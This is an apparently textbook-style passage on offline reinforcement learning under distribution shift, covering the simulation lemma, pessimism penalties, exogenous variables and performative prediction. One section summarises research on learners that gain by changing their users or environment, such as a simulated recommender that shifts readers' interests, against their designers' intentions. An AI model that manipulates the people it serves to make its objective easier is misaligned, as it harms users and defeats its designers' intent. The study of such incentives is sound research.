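This bound, known as the *simulation lemma*, is often loose. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the looseness to the way the usual proof adds up errors. It counts a fresh 5% of misplaced probability at every step, which over a long run amounts to more than all the probability there is. They derive the largest difference that can actually occur, and they give an example that reaches it. One state pays 1 at every step for ever. In the changed world, the agent has a 5% chance at each step of falling into another state, which pays nothing and has no way out. A 5% change everywhere has the following effect:

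| γ | Maximum value | Simulation lemma | Largest actual difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |

In the bottom row, the lemma's figure is nearly five times the most the agent could lose. The actual differences are still large. A 5% chance of a fatal slip at each step reduces the value by 31% at γ = 0.9 and by 83% at γ = 0.99, because an agent that looks further ahead has more steps in which to slip.

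Total variation can also be large when nothing important has changed. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television playing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static is a poor copy of the room, but every policy has the same value in both. This change contributes zero to the identity because the old values of the next states do not depend on the static. The bound does not reflect this because it depends only on the size of the change.

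### What the change adds to the loss

The identity follows one policy from one world to another. An agent's loss, however, is its distance from the best policy in the world where it works, and that policy may be a new one. Let π̂ be the learned policy, let π′ be the best policy in the changed world, and let D be the largest value difference between the two worlds for any policy. The loss in the changed world then splits into three parts:

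v(π′, W′) − v(π̂, W′) = [v(π′, W′) − v(π′, W)] + [v(π′, W) − v(π̂, W)] + [v(π̂, W) − v(π̂, W′)]

Each outer bracket compares one policy across the two worlds, so neither exceeds D. The middle bracket compares two policies in the old world. It is at most the old loss because π′ cannot do better there than the old world's best policy. So the new loss is at most the old loss plus 2D. Lobel and Parr use this argument for a policy that is optimal in an approximate model, where the middle bracket is never positive.

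Pessimism limits the old loss, and more records from the nominal environment shrink it towards zero. Neither affects D, which depends only on the two worlds. In the example with γ = 0.9, D can be as large as 3.10, so the bound allows a loss of 6.2 out of a possible 10 even if the learner has unlimited data and has found the best policy in the old world.

In the example of the robot with two routes, route A has 900 recorded trips and a score of 0.755, and route B has four trips and a score of 0.32. Suppose somebody resurfaces the floor along route A, and the robot's wheels slip on the new surface. A's success rate falls from 80% to 30%, while B's stays at 50%. The logs haven't changed, so the scores haven't either, and the robot still takes route A.

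| Recorded trips on A | Score of A | Score of B | Route taken | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 0.755 | 0.32 | A | 80% | 30% |
| 90,000 | 0.795 | 0.32 | A | 80% | 30% |

With a hundred times as many trips, the learner makes the same choice with higher confidence. Its penalty on A falls from 0.045 to 0.0045, so it uses 0.795 as a high-probability lower bound on the success rate, but the actual rate is 0.30.

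The robot's loss is 0.20, the gap between B's 50% success rate and A's 30%. The general bound gives 1.0, since D is 0.50 here (the fall in A's success rate) and the old loss was zero. The actual loss is smaller because B did not improve and because A's original lead of 0.30 offset part of its fall. If resurfacing had cut A's success rate to 55%, the robot would have delivered fewer parcels, but its choice would still have been right, because a change makes a decision wrong only when it reverses the order of the options.

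A learner without the penalty would have done better here. It preferred route B because of four lucky trips, and it would now deliver 50% of its parcels. But it had no more information about the resurfacing than the pessimistic learner. If route B had been resurfaced instead, the learner without the penalty would have delivered fewer parcels, and the pessimistic one would have gone on delivering 80%.

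Scarce data can accidentally protect against a change. With an estimate of 80% for A, the lower confidence bound is below the new rate of 30% only if the logs contain seven trips or fewer. The range of success rates that the learner has not ruled out is then wide enough to include the new rate. As records accumulate, the range narrows and the protection disappears.

A long record can also slow the recovery. Suppose the robot keeps working, adds each new trip to its record and recalculates its scores. Starting with 900 old trips, it would make roughly 13,500 more along route A, and fail on about 9,400 of them, before A's score fell below B's. Starting with 90,000 old trips, it would need about 2 million more. The old successes keep A's average up, and the penalty keeps B's score at 0.32 although B succeeds half the time. A learner that knew when the resurfacing happened could discard the older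 trips on A, but the scores don't show when each trip was made.

Keeping to recorded actions does not fully protect a policy when the dynamics change. *DARA* considers deterministic environments, in which each recorded step shows exactly what an action does, so the records are enough to evaluate any policy that uses only recorded steps. If the records come from an environment with different dynamics, that evaluation is wrong for at least some of the actions the policy takes, however closely the policy follows the records. In the paper's medical example, doctors may have few records of one patient and many of others with the same condition, but patients respond differently to treatment.

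Some methods make a separate deduction for errors in the learned model, but this does not help either. In *SAMBO-RL*, Luo and colleagues estimate the mismatch between the model and the real environment with a classifier trained to distinguish recorded steps from simulated ones. If the world has changed since the recording, a deduction of zero would mean only that the model matches the world as it was when the steps were recorded.

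### Situations that are new for every action

Suppose the heating fails and ice forms across the whole building. No recorded trip took place on ice, so the learner has no data on either route in these conditions. Each route gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1, so their scores are equal even if A works 10% of the time on ice and B works 50%. The robot takes whichever route its tie-breaking rule selects, such as the first on the list.

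*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as proportional to the uncertainty of each estimate. On ice, that uncertainty is the same for both routes, which causes the tie.

A method that measures familiarity by similarity to past trips, instead of by exact counts, might break the tie. If ice looks like a wet floor to the robot's sensors, and most of the wet-floor trips went along route A, then A will seem more familiar and the robot will take it. It will choose A because the people who collected the data usually took that route on wet floors, which may have nothing to do with what either route is like when frozen.

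MOReL's artificial halt state does not solve the problem. On the ice every simulated action leads there, so the policy learns nothing about how to choose between them. The halt state also exists only in the model, so a real robot on ice cannot enter it, and its controller will still send some command to the wheels. Stopping becomes an option only if the designers include it as an action, which requires a different kind of method. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), for example, studies a learner that has data from both the old and the new environment and may abstain when the dynamics have shifted arbitrarily.

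More data of the same kind may not help on the ice. Xie and colleagues prove a guarantee that splits the error into two parts. Where the data cover a policy's experience reasonably well, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records. Elsewhere, the error depends on how much the value functions that still fit the data disagree about the uncovered region, and more records may not reduce it.

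That disagreement is sometimes small. If every value function that fits the records gives the same values in the new region, the learner can act well there without having seen it. This happens when the problem has a known structure that lets the learner infer what is true in one place from what is true in another. A robot that knows two corridors are identical can learn about one from trips in the other, but its logs contain nothing comparable about ice.

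### Would a larger penalty have helped?

Making the robot more cautious with a larger penalty would not have protected it from the change. Once the penalty constant is large enough to put route A ahead, increasing it only widens A's lead. Route B is better after the resurfacing, and the robot would have chosen it only with a smaller penalty.

The penalty favours actions with many records, but there is no general reason to expect changes in the world to leave those actions unaffected. A heavily used floor, for example, wears out first and is the most likely to need resurfacing. A larger penalty would give some protection if changes mostly affected seldom-used actions, but the designer would have to know this from a source other than the logs.

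A designer could also allow for the change itself. With γ = 0.9, a maximum value of 10 and a change of at most 0.05 anywhere, subtracting 0.45 from the reward at every step lowers every policy's value by 4.5 and gives a forecast that holds in both the old world and the changed one. But in a task that never ends, the subtraction is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy comes out best. To alter the decision, the allowance has to be larger for actions that a change could hurt more, and working that out requires a stated set of possible changes. Shi and Chi note that the ordinary penalty no longer applies in that setting. The worst-case value over a set of worlds depends nonlinearly on the recorded dynamics, so its estimation error needs a penalty of its own.

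A larger penalty can help if the robot has a safe alternative. Suppose a delivery earns 1, a failed trip breaks the parcel and earns −1, and staying in the depot earns 0 for certain. Route A was worth 0.60 per trip before the resurfacing and is worth −0.40 after it, so staying in the depot is now better. Because these rewards range from −1 to 1, the penalty constant doubles from 1.36 to 2.72, but it would have to be above 18 to keep the robot in the depot based on the old logs. The robot would then have stayed in the depot before the resurfacing too, giving up 0.60 per trip. With 90,000 recorded trips, the constant would have to be above 180, because the penalty is designed to shrink as the data grow.

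Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) ran the most direct experimental test of large penalties in new situations, in *Generalization in offline RL*. In their task, a simulated two-jointed arm has its shoulder somewhere on a circle and has to bring its hand to a target at the centre. They trained neural networks on four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested them on positions left out of training. To isolate the effect of pessimism, they gave the networks pessimistic values to copy instead of having them learn values from logs, and varied the largest gap between these values and the true ones.

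In one set, the pessimism was symmetric, meaning that it was the same for all four positions. In the other it broke the symmetry. The average scores in new positions, where the best possible is about 1, were:

| Largest gap from the true value | Symmetric pessimism | Asymmetric pessimism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

A gap of 10 is about ten times the highest achievable return, yet with symmetric pessimism it did no harm. The same amount of pessimism, distributed unevenly, made the network fail in most new positions and cut its score in the training positions to 0.51. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, symmetric pessimism of any size allows the best possible performance in new positions, provided the best action's value stays far enough above the others. They also prove that in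 some problems a mild asymmetric penalty is certain to do worse than a much larger symmetric one.

This partly supports the reply, since a very large penalty need not stop an agent from coping with new situations. But in offline learning the data determine the shape of the penalty, and they are seldom symmetric. When the researchers trained IQL, a widely used offline method, on expert recordings from one shoulder position, it scored 0.49 in new positions. The score rose to 0.98 when they added a training term that pushed the network to give the same output for a recorded situation and for copies of it rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. With recordings of poor behaviour, the added term raised the score from 0.32 to 0.85.

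The experiment used one simulated arm, and the new positions came from the same distribution as the training positions. The improvement came from the researchers knowing in advance that rotating the whole arrangement leaves the correct movements unchanged. An icy floor is not a rotated copy of a dry one, so the robot's designers would have no such fact to add.

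## Can an agent steer clear of a change it did not cause?

An agent can undo a shift it causes by going back to acting as the recorded drivers did. It cannot undo an exogenous shift, because the roadworks stay on the bridge whichever way the courier drives. It can still avoid the effects of some exogenous shifts, since a change in dynamics does not affect the performance of a policy that never visits the places where the dynamics changed.

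### Changes with a way round

The courier can avoid the roadworks by taking the ring road, where 60% of parcels arrive on time. That is 30 percentage points below the 90% that the courier used to achieve over the bridge, but staying on the bridge would lower the rate by 70 points.

No policy can avoid a change in starting states, because the agent's first situation comes before its first action. If the firm wins a contract in the suburb, the agent starts its day there under every policy. Likewise, a hospital's treatment policy does not determine which patients arrive. Some policies are less sensitive than others to a new mix of starting states. For example, the robot that always took the corridor succeeded 70% of the time on both wet and dry floors, but it still met as many wet floors as it would have under any other policy.

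An agent can only partly avoid a change in physics that applies everywhere. Suppose a cold spell gives every step a 5% chance of a fatal slip. A robot would complete a 20-step route 36% of the time and a 10-step route 60% of the time, so it can reduce its risk by taking the shorter one. It can avoid the risk entirely only by staying where it is.

Even when a detour exists, the agent has to notice the change in time to take it. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) uses a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, where traffic can block three points at random. The taxi observes at every step which points are blocked and has to adapt its route. If one point became blocked more often after training, the taxi could still see each blockage and drive round it, but it would choose between waiting and making a detour based on the old frequency.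 A courier who learns of the roadworks only on reaching the bridge has less chance to avoid them.

### When a penalty happens to help

The pessimism penalty steers the agent towards well-recorded actions, so it steers the agent away from a change only if the change affects other actions. Suppose a courier can take a main road or a back lane, and the logged success rates are the true ones. The penalty is 1.36/√n, as for the delivery robot.

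| Route | Recorded trips | On time | Penalty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main road | 2,000 | 80% | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Back lane | 20 | 95% | 0.30 | 0.65 |

A courier who applies the penalty takes the main road, and one who doesn't takes the lane. Suppose a flood then cuts one route's on-time rate to 10%.

| Courier | No flood | Flood on the lane | Flood on the main road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
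| With penalty (main road) | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Without penalty (lane) | 95% | 10% | 95% |

With the penalty, the agent scores 15 points lower if nothing changes, 70 higher if the lane floods and 85 lower if the main road floods. If the main road never floods, the penalty raises the average score when the lane has more than an 18% chance of flooding. If the main road has a 20% chance of flooding, the lane's chance has to be above 34%.

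Thin records are sometimes a hint about where the trouble will be. If the drivers avoided the lane because they knew it floods, the penalty reflects their knowledge even though no one wrote it down, but if they avoided it because an old map left it out, the low count is unrelated to flooding. The logs look the same in both cases. And if a rival firm fills whichever road the courier prefers, the busy route is the most likely to get worse.

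*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) gives an example in which a change to the action the old data covers makes that data useless. In the environment that produced the data, the third of three actions is best and the behaviour policy always takes it, so the records cover the best policy perfectly. In the new environment, the first action is best, and the records contain nothing about it. A learner that continues to learn after deployment has to explore, and its total loss over K episodes is of order √K, however many old records it has. A pessimistic learner that never explores would keep taking the third action, so its loss would grow in proportion to K. If the first action is better by 0.2, the pessimistic learner would lose 2,000 over 10,000 episodes, while the exploring learner would lose on the order of 100, leaving constants aside.

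Defining coverage by the new environment's best policy might restore the guarantee, but according to the paper, that definition may not make sense when the two environments differ a lot. In practice, the people who collect the data don't know what that policy will be.

A policy trained on narrow data can also be slow to find another route once it starts exploring. Ni and colleagues suggest preparing a policy that keeps several ways of acting, even some that the data support less well. The courier would then leave the depot with some inclination to try the lane.

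### States with a part the agent cannot influence

In some problems the distinction between what the agent causes and what it doesn't is built into the state. A small trader decides how many shares to hold but has almost no effect on the share price. A dam operator decides how much water to release but not how much rain falls. Call the part that the agent influences e, for *endogenous*, and the other part x, for *exogenous*. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call x exogenous if the transition probabilities factor as

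P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a)

The next price depends on the current price, not on the trader's shares or actions, while the trader's next holding can depend on all three. As with rush hour, ordinary price movements follow a fixed rule P(x′ | x) and are not a distribution shift, but a crash that changes the rule is.

The factorisation is usually an approximation. Maran and colleagues treat the inflow to a reservoir as exogenous, but their inflow includes evaporation, which depends on the area of the water's surface. Their assumption therefore holds for a reservoir with nearly vertical walls and little evaporation.

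Dietterich and colleagues wanted to speed up learning. Their motivating case was a mobile phone network, where the agent sets the signal strength at which users may switch to another frequency band, and the reward falls as the percentage of users with low bandwidth rises. That percentage depends mostly on how many people are using their phones, so an agent needs many trials to see whether its setting made a difference. The researchers prove that if the reward is the sum of a part that depends only on x and a part that the agent can affect, then the best achievable value is also a sum of two such parts. The first part is the same for every policy, so the agent can ignore it without changing which policy is best.

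They also give two algorithms that find x in recorded data by searching for combinations of state variables whose next values depend on neither the action nor the rest of the state. In a simulator built from five days of data on 105 cells, learners that used only the second part of the reward converged in 165 steps. A learner with the full reward had made 73% of that improvement by then and needed 90 more steps for the rest.

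### Why one policy's records serve every policy

The starting price has the same distribution for every policy, and each later price depends only on the one before. So prices have the same distribution at every step whatever the trader does, and the occupancy of x is the same for all policies. The agent-induced part of the shift in x is therefore exactly zero, and the logs cover x equally well for cautious and reckless traders.

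A penalty for rarely seen prices would therefore not help, because it would lower the value of every policy by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

A penalty on rarely seen actions can do harm here. Suppose the logs come from someone who watched the market but never sold, on a day when the price went from 10 to 12 to 9. A count-based penalty would make selling look as bad as possible, even though one can work out from the prices that selling one share at the second step would have brought in 12.

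Liu, Wright and White (2021), in *Exploiting Action Impact Regularity and Exogenous State Variables for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm. For each recorded price movement, the algorithm simulates every action from every possible holding and assumes the price would have moved the same way. It needs a known reward and at least an approximate model of the part of the state the agent controls, both of which are simple bookkeeping for a trader.

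The algorithm also allows actions to have a small effect on x. A problem has *action impact regularity* of size ε if, for any two actions, the distributions of the next x differ by at most ε in total variation. Over H steps, the algorithm's loss is at most 2·Vmax·H·(ε + εₚ), where εₚ is the error in the model of the controllable part, plus an error from the function approximator and a sampling error that shrinks with more data. The bound requires no assumption about which actions the data contain. But for a task of 100 steps, an impact of 0.001 adds 0.2·Vmax to the bound, and an impact of 0.005 adds Vmax, so the bound guarantees nothing.

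In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, an agent has to sell 10 shares within 100 steps. They collected data with a random policy, a near-optimal one and one that never sold. Their algorithm beat all the others on all three datasets, even though the researchers gave the other algorithms an advantage by tuning them in the real environment. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) failed when the data came from a policy far from the best.

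The most informative comparison was with a method that had the same knowledge of the reward and the controllable part, but learned how prices move separately for each action. That method did badly on data from the never-sell policy and the near-optimal one, which suggests that the new algorithm did better partly because of its assumption about prices, and not just because of its extra knowledge. On an inventory task, CQL also did well, but not as well as the new algorithm. The new algorithm also did better in tests with historical bitcoin prices and a hybrid car, but the agent's impact was very close to zero in both.

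Agents that learn while they act benefit from the same structure. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* that such agents don't need to explore, because every run gives unbiased information about all policies. In the one-step case, each observation of x shows what every action would have earned. All actions have the same number of records, so none can look best merely because it has only one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss after 100 observations is at most 0.11 for ten actions and 0.19 for a thousand.

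This depends on knowing the reward and how the controllable part works. Liang and colleagues prove that if either is unknown, then for any method that never explores, there are problems where its loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. An offline learner that doesn't know both still needs a penalty for the controllable part.

When an agent has some control over its next state, its caution can depend on how much. An online shop's search engine, for example, may serve a customer who types one query and leaves, or one whose next query depends on what the engine recommended. In *Selective Uncertainty Propagation in Offline RL*, Krishnamurthy, Gangwani and colleagues (2023) estimate how much each action shifts the distribution of the next state from what the behaviour policy would produce, and carry uncertainty back from later steps only to that extent. Pessimistic value iteration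 carries all of it back, which they consider needlessly conservative when actions hardly affect the next state.

### When the uncontrolled part changes

The agent's actions do not affect x, which makes the old records useful but also means the agent cannot avoid a change in x. If the rule P(x′ | x) changes, the occupancy of x changes by the same amount for every policy, so a trader cannot bring back the old market by trading differently.

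A trader can limit the effect of a market change they did not cause. Suppose a share costs 100 in the morning and either 102 or 98 in the afternoon. In the logs it rises on 70% of days, so a trader relying on them would wait until the afternoon to sell, expecting 100.8 on average. Then the market turns and the share rises on only 30% of days, so waiting brings in 99.2 on average. A trader who sells in the morning gets 100 both before and after the change, because they no longer hold the share in the afternoon.

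In other cases the change affects everyone but alters no decision. Dietterich and colleagues describe a car that drives to the office every morning. Its reward is the sum of a term for the chosen road and a term for traffic in the whole network. More traffic changes the return of every route equally, so the best route stays the same.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) proves that if rewards depend only on the endogenous variables, then the value of any policy that ignores the exogenous variables also depends only on the endogenous ones. A change in the exogenous variables therefore reaches every such policy but does not lower its value.

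A change in x is also easier to notice than a change in one road, because the trader still sees the afternoon's prices after selling in the morning, whereas a courier who avoids the bridge gets no evidence of when the roadworks end. Pooling old and new records still delays the trader's response, as it did for the robot on the resurfaced route. With 1,000 days of old logs, the trader would need another 1,000 days of new ones before waiting looked worse than selling in the morning.

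### Distractors that inflate the penalty

Cameras record many things that the agent can't control and that don't matter to its task, such as traffic passing behind a robot. Many MOPO-style methods measure uncertainty by how much the predictions of several learned models differ, and when the models predict the whole picture, their predictions of the traffic differ too. With exact models, a penalty for traffic alone would cancel out, as it does for rare prices. But practical models compress the picture into a single code that mixes robot and traffic, so the penalty poorly measures how unfamiliar the robot's own movements are.

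In *SeMOPO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2024) split the code into a part that responds to actions and a part that doesn't, with a separate set of models for each. Together, the two parts must reproduce the picture. The policy takes only the controllable part as input, and the penalty is the models' disagreement about that part alone. The researchers prove a bound of the same form as the one for pessimistic value iteration, with the penalty counted only on controllable states.

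When actions look random, their effects are hard to tell apart from background movement. SeMOPO therefore trains on one recorded run at a time at first, so that each batch comes from a single policy, and later samples from the whole dataset. In the paper's comparison, this had a probability above 0.8 of beating ordinary random sampling.

Wan and colleagues tested SeMOPO on five simulated control tasks with three datasets each. In the four locomotion tasks, they replaced the background with videos of driving cars. Every method failed on the humanoid task, but SeMOPO had the highest average score on 9 of the other 12 datasets. On one dataset from a moderately good walker policy, it scored 0.45, while simple imitation scored 0.69.

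SeMOPO estimated lower uncertainty than Offline DV2, a similar method that doesn't separate the parts. Offline DV2 gave similar estimates to frames with similar backgrounds even when the robot's movements in them were very different.

After training, the researchers also changed the uncontrolled part by replacing the greyscale backgrounds with coloured ones. In the following scores, 1 is the best return in the task's recorded data. "Replay" data come from a policy's training history.

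| Task and data | SeMOPO, greyscale | SeMOPO, coloured | Offline DV2, greyscale | Offline DV2, coloured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, random | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Walker, replay | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Cheetah, random | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Cheetah, replay | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

SeMOPO stayed ahead of the other methods in all four cases. It kept most of its score in three of them but lost over 40% in the fourth, the walker's replay data. Each setting had four training runs, so small differences mean little. The test changed only the scenery, so it provides no evidence about a robot whose legs start to respond differently.

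The method also assumes that the two parts evolve independently, and Wan and colleagues leave interactions between them to future work. The assumption is reasonable for a video playing behind a robot, but not for ice on the floor. The robot doesn't control the ice either, but the ice affects every step the robot takes, and a robot whose policy filtered out the ice would fall.

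## What if people, markets or opponents react to the agent?

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical models of past data can be a poor guide to the effects of a new government policy, because people's behaviour depends on the policy they live under. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*. One of his examples was the relation between inflation and unemployment. Unemployment had been lower in years of higher inflation, but a government could not rely on this relation to create jobs by letting prices rise, because it depended on what firms and workers expected. Once a government raised inflation on purpose, they would come to expect it and set prices and wages accordingly, and the relation would break down.

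An agent trained on recorded data has the same problem if people, markets or opponents respond to it. Let W(π) be the world as it becomes once policy π is at work in it. The records then come from W(β), a world that had adapted to the behaviour policy β, and the total shift splits as follows:

d(π, W(π)) − d(β, W(β)) = [d(π, W(β)) − d(β, W(β))] + [d(π, W(π)) − d(π, W(β))]

The last bracket is the performative shift. Unlike the shift from the roadworks, it would vanish if the agent kept acting as the logged drivers did. But the records contain no direct evidence about W(π), because nobody had deployed π when they were made. The compliance assumption also fails. Jin and colleagues' theorem compares policies in W(β), and that world changes as soon as the chosen policy is deployed.

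### Learners that gain by changing their users

A recommender system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change in an algorithm's data that its own behaviour causes. If a crash predictor trained on summer roads is then used in snow, the shift is not auto-induced. Auto-induced shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the collisions it predicts.

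The researchers built two small tests to find out when a learner exploits such a shift against its designers' intentions. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The designers intend it to predict zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting just above 0.5 raises the average loss on the second number by about 0.25 per step and lowers the average loss on the first by 1 at the next step.

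The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. The discount factor is zero, so an agent that works as intended ignores the next step and defects.

Learners trained with simple gradient methods passed both tests. Many failed under population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that has made its own future easier tends to be among the best when learners are compared, so it gets copied. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

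Q-learning, a standard algorithm, failed the prisoner's dilemma in three of five runs even without this outer selection, continuing to cooperate 80–90% of the time. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so its estimate of the value of cooperating came mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, which give higher rewards.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefits another. This brought behaviour in both tests close to normal but did not work in their simulated news recommender. In that simulation, showing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and how often users return depends on how much they like the top article. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, and it also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation is built so that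 users' interests change, so the result is evidence about learners, not about real readers.

Offline training also hides the incentive, since a learner that never acts gets no data on its own effects. Krueger and colleagues think this protection may be brittle. The records may reflect the behaviour policy's effects on its users, and a learner that maximises clicks over months of such records can learn which recommendations made people easier to please. A pessimism penalty would do little to discourage those recommendations if they are common in the records.

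### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it considers risky, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default. The paper distinguishes two goals for a model that affects outcomes in this way. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that arise while it is in use, so that retraining would return the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce.

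Their formulas for a biased coin also apply to the bank. Suppose that at the standard interest rate, 70% of applicants in one half default and 30% in the other half do. Each point of forecast above 50% raises the default rate by a quarter of a point through higher interest, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount. If the forecast is f and the default rate is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The results for the risky group are below, and the other group's are the mirror image.

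| Forecasting rule | Forecast | Actual default rate | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate at standard interest | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable forecast is correct. The optimal forecast is 10 points too high, but it has the lowest error because it pushes more of the risky group into default, and an outcome that happens 80% of the time is easier to predict than one that happens 77% of the time. "Optimal" refers only to the bank's forecasting error. Applicants in the risky group would be better off under either of the other rules, but the other group defaults least under the optimal rule, at 20%.

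The usual response to a shift in the data is to retrain. Suppose a bank starts by forecasting a 50% default rate for everyone and observes 70% in the risky group. It then forecasts 70% for that group and observes 75%, then forecasts 75% and observes 76.25%. Each round closes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition under which retraining converges on a single stable model. Suppose that the loss curves upwards by at least m in the model's parameters (*strong convexity*) and that its slope changes by at most L per unit of change in the parameters or the data (*smoothness*). Suppose also that moving the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε in earth mover's distance, the average distance that data points have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining then multiplies the distance between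 two models by at most εL/m, so it converges if ε < m/L.

The guarantee needs all three conditions, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also points out. If the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, retraining can jump between two extremes forever, no matter how weak the reaction is. An abrupt reaction can also prevent convergence. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, and all take it otherwise. A forecaster that retrains will then alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100% and be wrong every time.

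Convergence does not guarantee a good result either. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together if the reaction is weak and the loss is strongly convex and does not vary steeply with the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error when ε is between m/(2L) and m/L.

### Retraining a policy when the dynamics respond

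*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends these ideas to agents whose policy changes both the rewards and the dynamics. Its smallest example has one state and two actions. Suppose the actions are taking a main road and taking a lane, and rival vans follow the courier onto the main road, which clears the lane. If the courier uses the main road for a share θ of trips, the reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for a trip on the main road and 0.5 + 0.2θ for a trip on the lane.

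Always taking the lane is stable and gives a reward of 0.5. Taking the main road a quarter of the time gives 0.525 on average, because it draws the rivals away from the lane. But that policy is not stable, because while it is in use the lane gives 0.55 and the main road 0.45. A retrained courier would therefore stop taking the main road and lose the advantage.

Retraining may also never settle, because reinforcement learning maximises a quantity that is linear in the occupancy. A tiny change in rewards can then move the best policy from one extreme to the other. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a *regulariser*, (λ/2)·‖d‖², from the objective, where ‖d‖² is the sum of the squared occupancies. This penalises concentrating on a few actions, so the best policy changes gradually as rewards change.

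To see how this works, suppose the rivals now crowd whichever road the courier prefers, so the main road pays 0.5 − 0.4θ and the lane pays 0.5 − 0.4(1 − θ). A courier who always takes the main road earns 0.1 per trip. Without a regulariser, retraining sends every trip to the lane, then every trip back to the main road, and so on for ever. With the regulariser, the share after retraining is

θ_new = 1/2 − (0.4/λ)·(θ − 1/2)

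With λ = 0.8, the share on the main road goes from 100% to 25%, 62.5%, 43.75% and eventually settles at 50%, where each trip yields 0.3. With λ at 0.4 or below, the share still jumps between 100% and 0%.

The general theorem of Mandal and colleagues guarantees convergence if the regularisation weight λ exceeds 12·S^(3/2)·(2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ)/(1 − γ)⁴, where S is the number of states, and εᵣ and εₚ limit how strongly the rewards and the dynamics react to a change in occupancy. For 10 states, γ = 0.9 and εᵣ = εₚ = 0.001, λ must exceed about 197,000. Regularisation that strong would outweigh any reward of ordinary size and spread the agent's visits as evenly as the dynamics allow.

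Much less can be enough in practice. In the paper's experiment, a learner steered a figure through a grid while other agents, who adapted to its policy, could override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining failed when the other agents responded very abruptly. When they responded more smoothly, it converged once λ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster.

Regularisation brings stability, but a stable policy may still get little reward. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates an environment with four actions, where the reward for an action equals the probability with which the policy takes it. A policy that chooses at random gets an average reward of 0.25 per step, and one that always takes the same action gets 1. Retraining that starts from the random policy stays there, because all four actions give the same reward under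 that policy. The paper's own algorithm, which searches directly for the optimal policy, improves steadily from the same starting point.

When the learner has only samples, every round of retraining is an offline learning problem in which the policy in use is the behaviour policy. Mandal and colleagues therefore have to assume a form of single-policy coverage in the changed environment. Later work has relaxed other assumptions. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, prove convergence for environments that have very many states but a linear structure. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers environments that adapt over several rounds, as commuters do, and finds that retraining converges under similar conditions.

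### Small steps, single agents and many copies

If the world reacts in proportion to the change in policy, staying close to the recorded policy limits the reaction. The earlier bound on loss in a changed world applies, with W(β) as the old world and W(π) as the new one. The learned policy's loss in W(π), measured against the best policy for that world, is at most its loss in W(β) plus 2D, where D is the largest difference the reaction makes to any policy's value. A small enough change in policy keeps D small, so the reaction adds little to the loss. The loss in W(β) can still be large if the recorded policy was far from the best.

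Not every pessimistic method keeps the new policy close to the old one. A count-based penalty allows a large change in behavior if the logs contain enough data on the new behavior, as with the courier firm whose logs contained 1,000 trips over the bridge. Methods that keep the new policy close to what the old drivers did limit the reaction better, although they are cruder when the environment doesn't change.

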